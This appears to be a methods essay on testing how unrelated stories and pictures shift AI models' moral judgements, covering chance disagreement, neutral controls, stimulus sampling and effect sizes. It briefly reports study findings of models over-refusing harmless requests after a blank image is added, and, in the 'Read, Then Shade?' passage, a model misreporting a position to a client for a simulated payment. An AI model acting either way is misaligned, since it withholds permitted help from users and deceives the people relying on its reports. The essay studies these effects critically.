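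The *comparison rule* must also be the same. The simplest rule compares one run with another. If the model helps in 9 of 10 baseline runs, 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the chance disagreement rate is 20%. If it helps in 8 of 10 runs with the garbage, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 36%. Comparing each baseline run with each garbage run gives 26 disagreements in 100 pairs, or 26%, which is slightly below the 28% average of the two chance rates even though the model helped less often with the garbage. Ten runs of one scenario are too few to show whether the garbage has an effect, so the researcher should average each of the three rates over many scenarios.

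Some researchers prefer to compare majority verdicts, which are steadier than single answers. This works if both sides of every comparison, including the chance comparison, use majorities of the same number of runs. A chance estimate is still necessary, because majorities of five runs eliminated only 39% of the disagreement in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a test that also works for free text. The test draws equal numbers of answers from the original and altered prompts and measures how similar they are within and between the two groups. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one. In a study with many scenarios, answers should be shuffled only within each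 scenario, so that differences between scenarios don't count as noise.

Exact repeats measure only how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. A paraphrase condition asks the same question in different words, which shows how much variation harmless rewording adds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats these as two separate checks. Suppose exact repeats disagree 3% of the time, paraphrases 8% and the garbage condition 8%. The garbage then changes answers more often than chance alone, but no more often than rewording does.

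Neither check can replace the other. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the same order. Without the exact repeats, those changes would have looked like an effect of order. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five models each gave the same verdict on both versions of a paraphrased scenario in 9 or 10 out of 10 pairs. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that changes its verdict 2% of the time from one that does so 15% of the time.

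Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, come close to this design. They tested how short cues, such as a user's stated preference, affect choices in three sets of questions, and repeated every baseline with the same number of trials. Choice rates changed by an average of 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points when the baselines were repeated, while the cues changed them by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3. Further controls used reworded cues and irrelevant sentences with similar grammar. The cues were relevant because they favoured one of the options, so we can't infer from their large effects what a photograph of garbage would do.

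If the budget is limited, testing more scenarios is usually better than repeating a few of them more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated chance disagreement from four cases and got 13.6%, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change. With sixteen cases, the estimate fell to 8.7% and the ranking of the decisions changed.

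## Estimating the direction and size of a shift

After measuring chance disagreement, a researcher still has to estimate which way a distractor moves the answers and how far. Both estimates depend heavily on what the distractor is compared with. The study behind the garbage photograph, by Shaw and colleagues, shows this well because it has neutral controls and gives average results for every model. Shaw and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that distractors shift moral judgements "by over 30% even in low-ambiguity scenarios", then revised this to "30% or more in some cases". In low-ambiguity scenarios, only one of the four main models shifted that much, and neutral stories produced most of the same shift.

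### Sixty stories and pictures

The 60 distractors are 30 stories and 30 pictures. Each set has ten negative, ten neutral and ten positive items. The stories come from IDEST, a database of short first-person narratives that people have rated for pleasantness from 1 to 9. Shaw and colleagues rewrote them in the second person to match the moral scenarios. In one negative story, a drunk man who smells of sweat and alcohol grabs your sleeve at a train station. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party, and in a positive one, you have coffee and a sandwich while reading the Saturday paper.

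They also removed extreme stories, such as one about a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from their usual duties. They removed stories with a moral lesson or a change of tone as well. The pictures come from a similar database called OASIS. After excluding pictures of people, animals and extreme scenes, Shaw and colleagues took the ten most pleasant, the ten least pleasant and the ten closest to the median.

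This screening was more careful than in most distractor studies, but the researchers relied on their own judgement instead of using blind raters. The drunk man may be relevant if the next question is whether to help a stranger. The three stories printed in the paper are more than 150 words long, while a MoralChoice scenario has one short sentence of context, so the distractor makes up most of the prompt.

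Shaw and colleagues paired every story with every item from three sets of moral questions:

- MoralChoice has 687 clear-cut scenarios, including the hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones. The model picks what it would do.
- Norm Bank is a collection of everyday situations. The model calls each of 500 situations good, acceptable or wrong.
- The third set has 250 long posts from r/AmItheAsshole, on which the model gives one of the forum's five verdicts and a short explanation.

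They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, all far behind today's leading models. They read answer probabilities instead of sampling answers, so chance disagreement adds very little noise. For Norm Bank and the Reddit posts, they assigned the answer letters at random.

### Moral choices after an unrelated story

These are the average probabilities of the decent action in the clear-cut MoralChoice scenarios:

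| Model | No story | Positive story | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

A negative story lowered Llama's average by 30 points, but a neutral story, such as the one about untangling hair, lowered it by 21, and a positive one lowered it by 22. Only the 9-point difference between the negative and neutral stories can be attributed to the negative tone. Without the neutral control, all 30 points would have looked like the effect of the negative tone.

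For the other three models, neutral stories changed the averages by half a point or less, so the tone accounts for nearly all of the drop after a negative story. That drop is only 1 to 3 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between negative and neutral stories is significant for Qwen, barely significant for Llama (p = 0.046), and not significant for Gemma or GPT-4.1.

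The direction of these shifts is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that takes the decent action 96% of the time has almost no room to improve, so anything that makes its answers more random will lower the average. Llama would produce the same results if it answered at random in 46% of the scenarios after a neutral story and in 65% after a negative one, and answered normally in the rest. A strong preference for one letter would look the same, because a model that always answers "A" scores 50% when its results are averaged over both answer orders. Publishing the results for each order separately would reveal such a preference.

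### Judging other people's behaviour

The effects on Norm Bank were much larger. This table gives the average probability of the verdict "It's wrong", and the last two columns give the rise after a negative story in percentage points:

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Rise from no story | Rise from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 48 | 53 |
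| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% | 31 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% | 24 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% | 32 | 25 |

All eight rises are significant after correction, and in every model most or all of the rise remains when the baseline is a neutral story instead of no story. This is the study's best evidence that tone moves answers in a predictable direction. Compared with no story, GPT-4.1 rose by about as much as Llama and by more than Qwen, which is an exception to Shaw and colleagues' remark that GPT-4.1 consistently shows smaller effects.

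It is much less clear that the models became stricter. With a story, Gemma gave "wrong" an average probability of 99.7% across 500 varied situations, whereas without one it gave "good" 27.6%. A model that calls almost everything wrong is not distinguishing good acts from bad ones, which looks more like a response bias than stricter moral standards. The model may even have been judging the story, in which someone grabs a stranger's sleeve. Many people would call that wrong, and Shaw and colleagues put the story in the system prompt, followed by an instruction to evaluate "the following scenario".

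A set of plainly good acts would help to separate these explanations. If a model also condemns someone for returning a lost wallet, the negative story has probably changed how the model answers or interprets the question. In MoralChoice, the story was part of the user's question instead of the system prompt, so we can't tell whether the larger effect on Norm Bank comes from judging others or from where the story appeared.

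### Why magnitude of change misleads

On the long Reddit posts, the direction varied from model to model. Negative stories lowered Qwen's probability of blaming the poster from 55% to 37%. They raised GPT-4.1's from 8% to 12%, but that increase isn't significant. They hardly changed Llama's. Gemma's clearest change came from positive stories, which lowered its probability of blaming the poster from 41% to 28%.

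Even Qwen's large shift is hard to call kinder or harsher, because the verdict that gained probability was "Not the Asshole", which on this forum means the other party is to blame. The explanations hardly changed. A classifier scored them for appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the average scores typically moved by less than 2 points.

Net shift and magnitude of change can differ widely. Gemma gave the verdict "Not the Asshole" an average probability of 41.05% with no story and 41.03% after a negative one, a net shift of only 0.02 points. But the probability for individual posts changed by an average of 22.5 points, with increases on some posts offsetting decreases on others.

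Suppose the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s. Their average magnitude is then

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × s.

A standard deviation of 28 points therefore gives a magnitude of about 22 points even when there is no net shift. When the scatter is large, a real shift also barely increases the magnitude. With a standard deviation of 25 points and no net shift, the magnitude is 19.9 points. If every answer then moves 5 points in the same direction, the magnitude rises to only 20.3.

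Shaw and colleagues tested whether the magnitude was greater than zero. For the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the smallest p-values are below 10⁻¹¹⁷. But a magnitude can't be negative, and it is zero only if no probability changes at all. Since any added text changes a model's computation, these p-values reject a hypothesis that was already implausible before the test.

A better test compares magnitudes between tones. In the ambiguous scenarios, the results were:

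| Model | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.6 points | 16.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 points | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.2 points | 20.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2 points | 11.4 points |

Negative tone adds at most 1.7 points. The shifts of 10 to 20 points show that the models' choices in ambiguous scenarios are easy to disturb, but they provide very little evidence about mood.

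### Pictures instead of stories

Pictures had weaker effects. In the clear-cut scenarios, replacing a neutral picture with a negative one lowered the probability of the decent action by 1.4 points for Gemma-3-4B, 1.4 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama and 0.5 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. All three differences are significant. Compared with no picture, a negative picture lowered the probability by 1.4, 2.6 and 0.3 points. The paper opens with an example of Gemma choosing an immoral action after an unpleasant picture, but on average negative pictures lowered Gemma's probability of the decent action only from 97.5% to 96.1%.

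Shaw and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Llama with both stories and pictures. Negative stories lowered its probability of the decent action by 6.9 points, compared with 2.6 for negative pictures.

The wording of the picture prompt makes a model more likely to assume that the garbage is at the scene of the accident. After the picture, the prompt reads "Later, you see the scene in the image", and the moral scenario follows. The same sentence appears with the neutral pictures, so it can't explain the difference between tones by itself, but it gives the model a reason to use whatever the picture contains.

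### Larger models, warnings and reasoning

Shaw and colleagues repeated the clear-cut scenarios with models of other sizes. The table shows by how many percentage points a negative story lowered the probability of the decent action. It leaves out the smallest Gemma model, which chose the decent action only about half the time even without a story.

| Model | Drop from no story | Drop from neutral story |
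|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 4B | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3B | 30.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama 11B | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 13.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 4B | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Larger Qwen models were much steadier than smaller ones when the baseline was no story, but this trend was far weaker when the baseline was a neutral story. The larger models were therefore steadier mostly because extra text of any kind affected them less. Gemma doesn't fit the trend, since its 27-billion-parameter version dropped by 11 points, nearly all of it due to tone, while its 4-billion-parameter version dropped by 2. Results from small models are thus an unreliable guide to larger ones, and can overstate or understate the shift.

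Training a model to follow instructions didn't have a consistent effect. Shaw and colleagues suggest that it may have made both Llama and Qwen more sensitive, but the figures in their appendix support this only for Llama. Compared with the no-story condition, Llama dropped 5 points before this training and 30 after it, while Qwen dropped 7 points before and 3 after.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight much newer models with the same 30 stories, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without a distractor. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed similar. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, each model's answers with and without a distractor averaged between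 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.61 for pairs of answers to unrelated cases.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results. A model can list the same considerations and still weigh them differently, and Kilov and colleagues didn't ask the models for a verdict. The similarity between answers to unrelated cases is also a low baseline. Comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered case would be more informative, because it would show whether 0.80 is as similar as a model's answers get. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect. They report which changes were significant, but not how large the changes were or in which direction.

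Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context made little difference in Shaw and colleagues' tests. The gap between negative and neutral stories shrank slightly for Llama (from 9.1 to 7.8 points), Qwen and GPT-4.1, and grew for Gemma (from 2.3 to 3.3). Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases are deeply embedded. But the general instruction doesn't identify the story as irrelevant, so a model could follow it and still treat the story as useful background. Telling the model, truthfully, that the story was chosen at random would be a stricter test.

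Switching on reasoning didn't narrow Qwen3-4B's gap between negative and neutral stories either. The gap was 4.4 points with reasoning and 3.5 without it, but this test used only two randomly chosen distractors per scenario, so the difference may be due to chance. The written reasoning is more informative. In one example, Qwen wrote that the user's experience with an untidy roommate might have put them in a bad mood and influenced the decision.

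Here the model seems to be predicting what the person in the story would do. The prompt encourages this, because the story describes what happened to "you", the next sentence begins with "Later", and the question asks what "you" would do. Shaw and colleagues added "Later" to make the story less relevant by separating it in time, but the word also joins the story and the scenario into one narrative. Making the story about an unnamed stranger and then asking what someone *should* do would show how much of the effect depends on this framing.

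### Why ten stories count as a small sample

Using ten stories is better than using a single photograph, but the ten are still a sample. Some stories will have larger effects than others, so the average depends partly on which ten the researcher used. Adding more dilemmas after each story doesn't remove that dependence.

Suppose the average effects of individual stories have a standard deviation of 8 points within each tone. With ten stories per tone, the standard error of the difference between two tones is at least

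√(8²/10 + 8²/10) ≈ 3.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval then extends about 7 points either way, whether the study has 100 dilemmas or 100,000. Suppose answers to the same story also vary by 20 points from one dilemma to the next. With 687 dilemmas, a researcher who treated all 6,870 answers per tone as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.4 points, roughly a tenth of the correct value. The study would need 128 stories per tone to reduce the true standard error to 1 point.

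Psychologists and linguists call this mistake the *fixed-effect fallacy*, because it treats the chosen materials as if they were the only ones of interest. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that, despite numerous warnings, researchers seldom account for the fact that their stimuli are a sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a similar mistake in research on prompts, where a study collects one answer per prompt and mistakes chance variation for an effect of the wording.

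Shaw and colleagues avoided the fallacy by using a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that estimates how much results vary between scenarios and between stories and widens the confidence intervals to match. Llama's corrected p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points for the 9-point difference between negative and neutral stories, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. The interval is this wide despite more than 20,000 pairs of a story and a clear-cut scenario. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* adds that the effect of a condition may itself vary from item to item, and that an analysis that ignores this may need further terms.

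Averaged over the four models, individual negative stories lowered the probability of the decent action by 5 to 15 percentage points in the clear-cut scenarios, and individual neutral stories lowered it by 2 to 8. Because these ranges overlap, a study with only one story of each tone could have found a larger drop after the neutral story. Llama accounts for more than 80% of the average drop after negative stories, so the averages for those stories mostly reflect one model.

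Accounting for the sampling of test materials can change a study's conclusion. GSM-Symbolic took 100 school mathematics problems, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that all 25 models tested did worse on the variants. It concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, treated the 100 problems as a sample, and found a significant change in only eight models.

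The other 12 models may have been affected even though their drops weren't significant. But a drop in every model isn't conclusive by itself, because all the models answered variants of the same 100 problems, and a quirk in those problems could lower every score at once. For example, Długosz and colleagues found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Stories in a distractor study could differ in similar ways, for example if the negative ones contain more strangers or more physical detail.

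Using more stories doesn't solve that problem if they all have the same flaw. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises earlier advice for recommending many stimuli but saying little about how to choose them, as if any set were a random sample. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasise that poor sampling can leave it unclear what an experiment manipulated and how far its result generalises.

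Matched pairs would deal with both problems. A researcher could write 50 stories in two versions each, identical except that the station smells of fresh bread in one and of urine in the other. Differences between the stories then largely cancel. If the effect of swapping the smell has a standard deviation of 5 points across the 50 stories, the standard error of the average effect is 5 / √50, or about 0.7 points.

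### Large effect sizes from answers that barely vary

Shaw and colleagues report their shifts in percentage points. Many psychologists would convert them to Cohen's d, which divides the shift by the standard deviation and can be very misleading for a model whose answers barely vary. Suppose a distractor lowers an average rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they might among people, d is 0.13, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. If a model gives nearly the same rating every time and the standard deviation is 0.1, the same 0.2-point shift gives a d of 2.

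Researchers have seen this when rerunning human experiments on models. In an early attempt, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, 2023) ran 14 experiments on GPT-3.5 and collected about 1,000 answers for each. They couldn't analyse six because the answers barely varied. One of the other eight tested a finding that people rate an expensive example of a cheap kind of thing as a more generous gift than a cheap example of an expensive kind, even if the second gift costs more. The effect was d = 0.78 in people and d = 9.25 in GPT-3.5.

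Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested whether a lack of variation explains such large effects. They ran the same 14 experiments on four models, including GPT-4o, at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were above 4.0 and the largest was 21.6, whereas the largest human effect in Park and colleagues' table is 2.5. Raising the temperature reduced the effect in most experiments, as expected if a small denominator inflates the effects. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and significant in the opposite direction at another.

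A larger project found a weaker form of the same tendency. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On a scale based on correlations, the models' effects were about two to three times as large as the published human effects. The published human effects may be too large because of selective publication. When the human study found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

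Li, one of the researchers, explains in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that repeated calls to a model essentially sample the same respondent, so answers within each group vary less than people's do. Cui and colleagues say the cleaner data may reveal real effects that noisy human samples missed. For a distractor study, the greater worry is that when answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference in wording between two conditions can produce a statistically significant difference in answers.

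More recent evidence suggests that whether an effect is exaggerated depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used language models to rerun an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. They gave each model a description of every participant, so its answers could vary even at temperature 0. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. It explained 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for a Gemma model, but 16.8% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which also produced Shaw and colleagues' 30-point drop.

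The headline figures from this one small Llama are therefore weak evidence about language models in general. Researchers comparing models with people should report each shift in the original units, with its confidence interval. If they need a standardised number, they can divide every shift by the same standard deviation, such as the one across people answering the same questions, so that a model doesn't look more sensitive just because its answers vary less.

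## Testing the effect of images

The neutral photographs that Shaw and colleagues used as a control are essential, because even a blank image can change how a model answers.

A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text. Developers build one by joining a language model to a *vision encoder*, a network that turns images into numbers (Yoshida, Sakajo et al., *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, 2025). In most designs, the encoder's output becomes a series of image tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. Even a blank image produces image tokens, so adding one to a question changes the model's input. Images and text in the training data are usually closely related, so models get little practice with images that are irrelevant to the question.

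### Blank and irrelevant pictures

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 open models refuse requests, testing five of them with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. Adding a plain white image clearly changed the willingness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in 10 and more lenient in 7. On 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 40% to 74%, while MiMo-VL-7B's fell from 44% to 20%.

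An ordinary photograph had about the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Neutral text matched to the image's token count had a much smaller or opposite effect in 11 of 15 settings, so the extra length doesn't explain the change. These models process tokens from left to right, so an image placed after the request can't affect how they process the request itself, yet refusals still changed. In four models, the change partly or wholly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues stopped later tokens from drawing on the image, which suggests that the image affects the step that determines the model's response.

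More capable models also react to pictures they should ignore. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models labelled how figuratively 200 sentences used phrases such as "kick the bucket". Each picture showed either the meaning the sentence intended or the opposite one, and the instructions said to ignore it. Adding a picture changed about 20% of the labels, whichever meaning it showed. For GPT-5.2, it changed 9% to 10%. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% because the changes cancelled out.

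Omar and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the presence of a picture matters but its content doesn't. The same model gave different labels with the two pictures in 17% of cases, and in 63% of those the label moved away from the meaning shown. If the content made no difference, the split should be about even. The cases come from only 200 sentences, so the 63% is less certain than it looks, but all but one of the models showed the same tendency. The content may well have had an effect, though not the predicted one. Neither Omar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured values.

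### Dilemmas presented as pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, did measure moral choices. They generated 84,240 dilemmas about whether to act, for example by sacrificing some people to save others, and gave them to six models in three forms:

- In text form, the model read a short description.
- In image form, it received a scene drawn in the style of a video game, with the description printed in the picture.
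- In caption form, it first described the picture and copied out the printed text, then answered from what it had written.

In 2,105 of the dilemmas, the researchers varied only the numbers of people, from ten sacrificed for each one saved to ten saved for each one sacrificed. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from acting in about 10% of cases to nearly always. Gemini-2.5-flash responded to the numbers equally well in every form, and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models was more consistent than the smaller one. Captions mostly gave the same results as text.

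Yang and colleagues call this visual distraction, but the picture is relevant to the task because it depicts the dilemma. In the image version, the dilemma appears only in the picture, and the accompanying prompt just says to answer the question with yes or no. The study therefore tests the effect of presenting the dilemma as an image instead of text. To test distraction, the researchers would have to leave the dilemma in the text and add an unrelated picture.

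*ABHBench* also uses pictures that depict the dilemma. In one scenario, the model decides whether to shoot an android in return for information that could protect people. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot 87% of the time with text alone and 40% with screenshots from the video game added. GPT-4o's rate dropped from 23% to 0.2% with the screenshots, but it also dropped to 0.1% when the game's dialogue was added without any pictures. For GPT-4o, the extra context may have mattered more than the images themselves.

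Pictures can replace the answer options too. *ValueGround* (2026) reports that, when the options were in text, Gemma disagreed that a wife earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. When the options were pictures, it chose the one showing tension and discomfort. This is a single example, and the model may have chosen the picture that best matched the topic.

### Different values or unused information

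The models could answer only yes or no. If "yes" always meant acting, LLaVA may have acted almost every time because of a bias towards answering "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports this bias in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks. *VaPR* (2025) found it in an earlier version of LLaVA, even when the correct answer was "no".

Reversing half the questions, for example to "Should you leave the lever alone?", would test this explanation. LLaVA's answers also hardly depended on the number of lives in any of the three forms, so the pictures can't have caused this insensitivity.

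LLaMA's flat response is different, because with text it did respond to the numbers. It might have come to care less about how many people die. It might also have the same priorities as before but make less use of the numbers when they arrive in a picture. Let u be the share of cases in which it uses the numbers, and g the rate at which it says "yes" in the remaining cases. Then

rate with images = u × rate with text + (1 − u) × g.

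With u = 0.1 and g = 0.32, the text rates of 10% and 60% become 30% and 35%, which is what Yang and colleagues observed. Two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two endpoints, so the match is not evidence that this happened. But it does show that the response can be flat without any change in values.

Other results for LLaMA are also consistent with a loss of information. With text, the log odds of acting were 0.42 lower when harming someone was the means of saving others than when the harm was a side effect. With images, the difference almost vanished (+0.06). A model that had adopted a new moral rule might ignore the numbers, but it would probably still respond to some other feature of the dilemma.

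One of LLaVA's results is harder to explain by lost information, which should shrink an effect towards zero. When acting also benefited the decision-maker, LLaVA's log odds of acting fell by 0.17 with text but rose by 0.46 with images (about 58% higher odds). This might be a real shift towards self-interest, but if LLaVA nearly always said "yes" in these dilemmas too, the estimate depends on a few "no" answers.

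### What the text-reading check rules out

Yang and colleagues checked that the models could read the pictures by asking them to copy out the text. In the dilemmas about numbers of lives, LLaVA's copies were a 95% match to the original, and the other models' copies were a match of about 99% or more. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the text was illegible.

The check was weaker for a set of 10,240 trolley problems that varied the characters' race, gender and profession as well as their number. The match was 84% for LLaMA and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, counting refusals as failures. The study's claim that images amplify demographic bias comes from this set. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the characters' attributes accounted for 58% of the explained variation with captions and 95% with images. But the shares must add up to 100%, so the attributes' share would rise if the number of characters had less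 influence, even if the attributes had no more influence than before. In the dilemmas that varied one attribute at a time, preferences between groups shrank towards zero with images.

Even a nearly perfect copy can contain an important mistake. In a 400-character description, misreading "ten" as "two" would still give a 99.5% match. Asking the model directly how many people are in danger on each side would be better.

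A correct answer to that question would show that the model can read the number, but not that it used the number in making its choice. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tests reading and use separately. A model sees a red circle above a numbered line and reports its position to a client. The prompt promises the model a simulated payment if the client ends up three units away from the true position. Qwen2.5-VL 3B read the position correctly in all 120 scenes when asked in a separate conversation. It reported the position that earned the payment all 120 times when the prompt gave the true position as text, but only 87 times when it had to read the position from the picture. With a plain instruction to add or subtract three, it was right all 120 times, so it could both read the picture and do the arithmetic.

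In a further condition, Hasani Balyani kept the picture and added the position as text. The model went back to 120 out of 120, so the picture wasn't interfering with the choice. The gap also nearly disappeared when the model wrote down the position before reporting, but not when it reported first. These results concern misreporting for a reward, not moral dilemmas, and the four models tested were small. But the design would transfer easily to dilemmas, by giving LLaMA both the picture and the dilemma as text. If its usual S-shaped response returned, that would mean it had been failing to use what was in the picture. If the response stayed flat, the picture itself would be affecting the choice.

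### Priming images added to language tasks

Other researchers have added pictures to tasks that text alone can solve, which is closer to a distractor study. Yoshida and colleagues gave four open models 13,307 factual questions and 1,821 sentences to classify as positive or negative. They compared text alone with four kinds of image: one that suggested the right answer, one that suggested a wrong answer, an unrelated one and random noise. For the sentences, the first three were a happy, a sad and a neutral emoji, assigned according to the correct answer. These are the accuracies on the sentences:

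| Model | Text only | Helpful emoji | Misleading emoji | Neutral emoji | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.2% | 93.0% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 92.1% | 95.0% | 79.6% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 90.9% | 99.8% | 16.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Phi-3.5 gave the answer that matched the emoji almost every time, even when the sentence meant the opposite. It may have been classifying the emoji instead of the sentence. The study used only one emoji of each kind, so its results are weak evidence about happy and sad pictures in general. Some of its helpful images were also plainly relevant to the questions. For a question about a hockey player's position, the picture came from the player's Wikipedia article and could have shown the answer.

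Yoshida and colleagues report that noise changed accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, but the average combines large changes in opposite directions. Noise raised mPLUG-Owl3's accuracy on the sentences by 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.2's by 8.5. The study didn't measure values, but it shows that even a picture without content can be a poor substitute for no picture.

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, comes closer to values. Six models played the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before choosing, they saw one of about 30 pictures of someone being kind and helpful or about 30 of someone being selfish and aggressive, with 200 runs per picture. The table shows how often five of the models defected:

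| Model | No picture | Kind picture | Selfish picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 37% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86% | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Selfish pictures led to more defection than kind ones in every model except LLaMA-3.2. Among those models, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points in GPT-4o and 5 to 10 points in the others shown. GPT-4o still had an effect size of d = 1.31 because its answers barely varied.

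Adding a kind picture raised Pixtral's defection rate by 26 points, far more than the 10-point difference between kind and selfish pictures. Ong notes that some models reacted to any image but leaves the cause to later work. Qwen's result is also unclear because the experiment had no blank or neutral picture. Kind pictures might have made Qwen more cooperative, or any picture might lower its defection rate and selfish ones might partly reverse that effect.

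A cooperative choice doesn't directly reveal a value either. The model might assume that the selfish person in the picture is its opponent and so expect defection. The prompts also always labelled cooperation C and defection D, so the result could partly reflect a preference for one of the letters.

In a second experiment, Ong showed the payoffs in a coloured table, with mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, or the other way round. Gemini defected 38% of the time when mutual defection was red and 96% when it was green. The two tables are a matched pair, so the colours are by far the most likely cause of the difference. But this is only one pair, and a model could reasonably interpret green as marking a recommended choice.

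### Photographs and word ratings

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of controls. The study had five vision-language models rate how concrete a word is, or how easily it brings an image to mind, and compared the ratings with published human norms for about 2,100 words. The models saw no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph retrieved for a different word, or one retrieved for the word itself.

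This table shows the typical error on words that people find hard to picture, rated on a seven-point scale (the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses):

| Model | No image | White | Noise | Photo for another word | Photo for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.91 | 2.67 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

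The result for Pixtral depends on the baseline. A photograph for the word made no difference compared with no image, but it more than doubled the error compared with a white image.

Noise halved Gemma's error on words that are hard to picture, but raised it from 1.09 to 2.57 on words that are easy to picture. The most likely explanation is that noise made Gemma give lower ratings to all words, which was correct only for the hard-to-picture ones. Testing only those words would have made this response bias look like better judgment.

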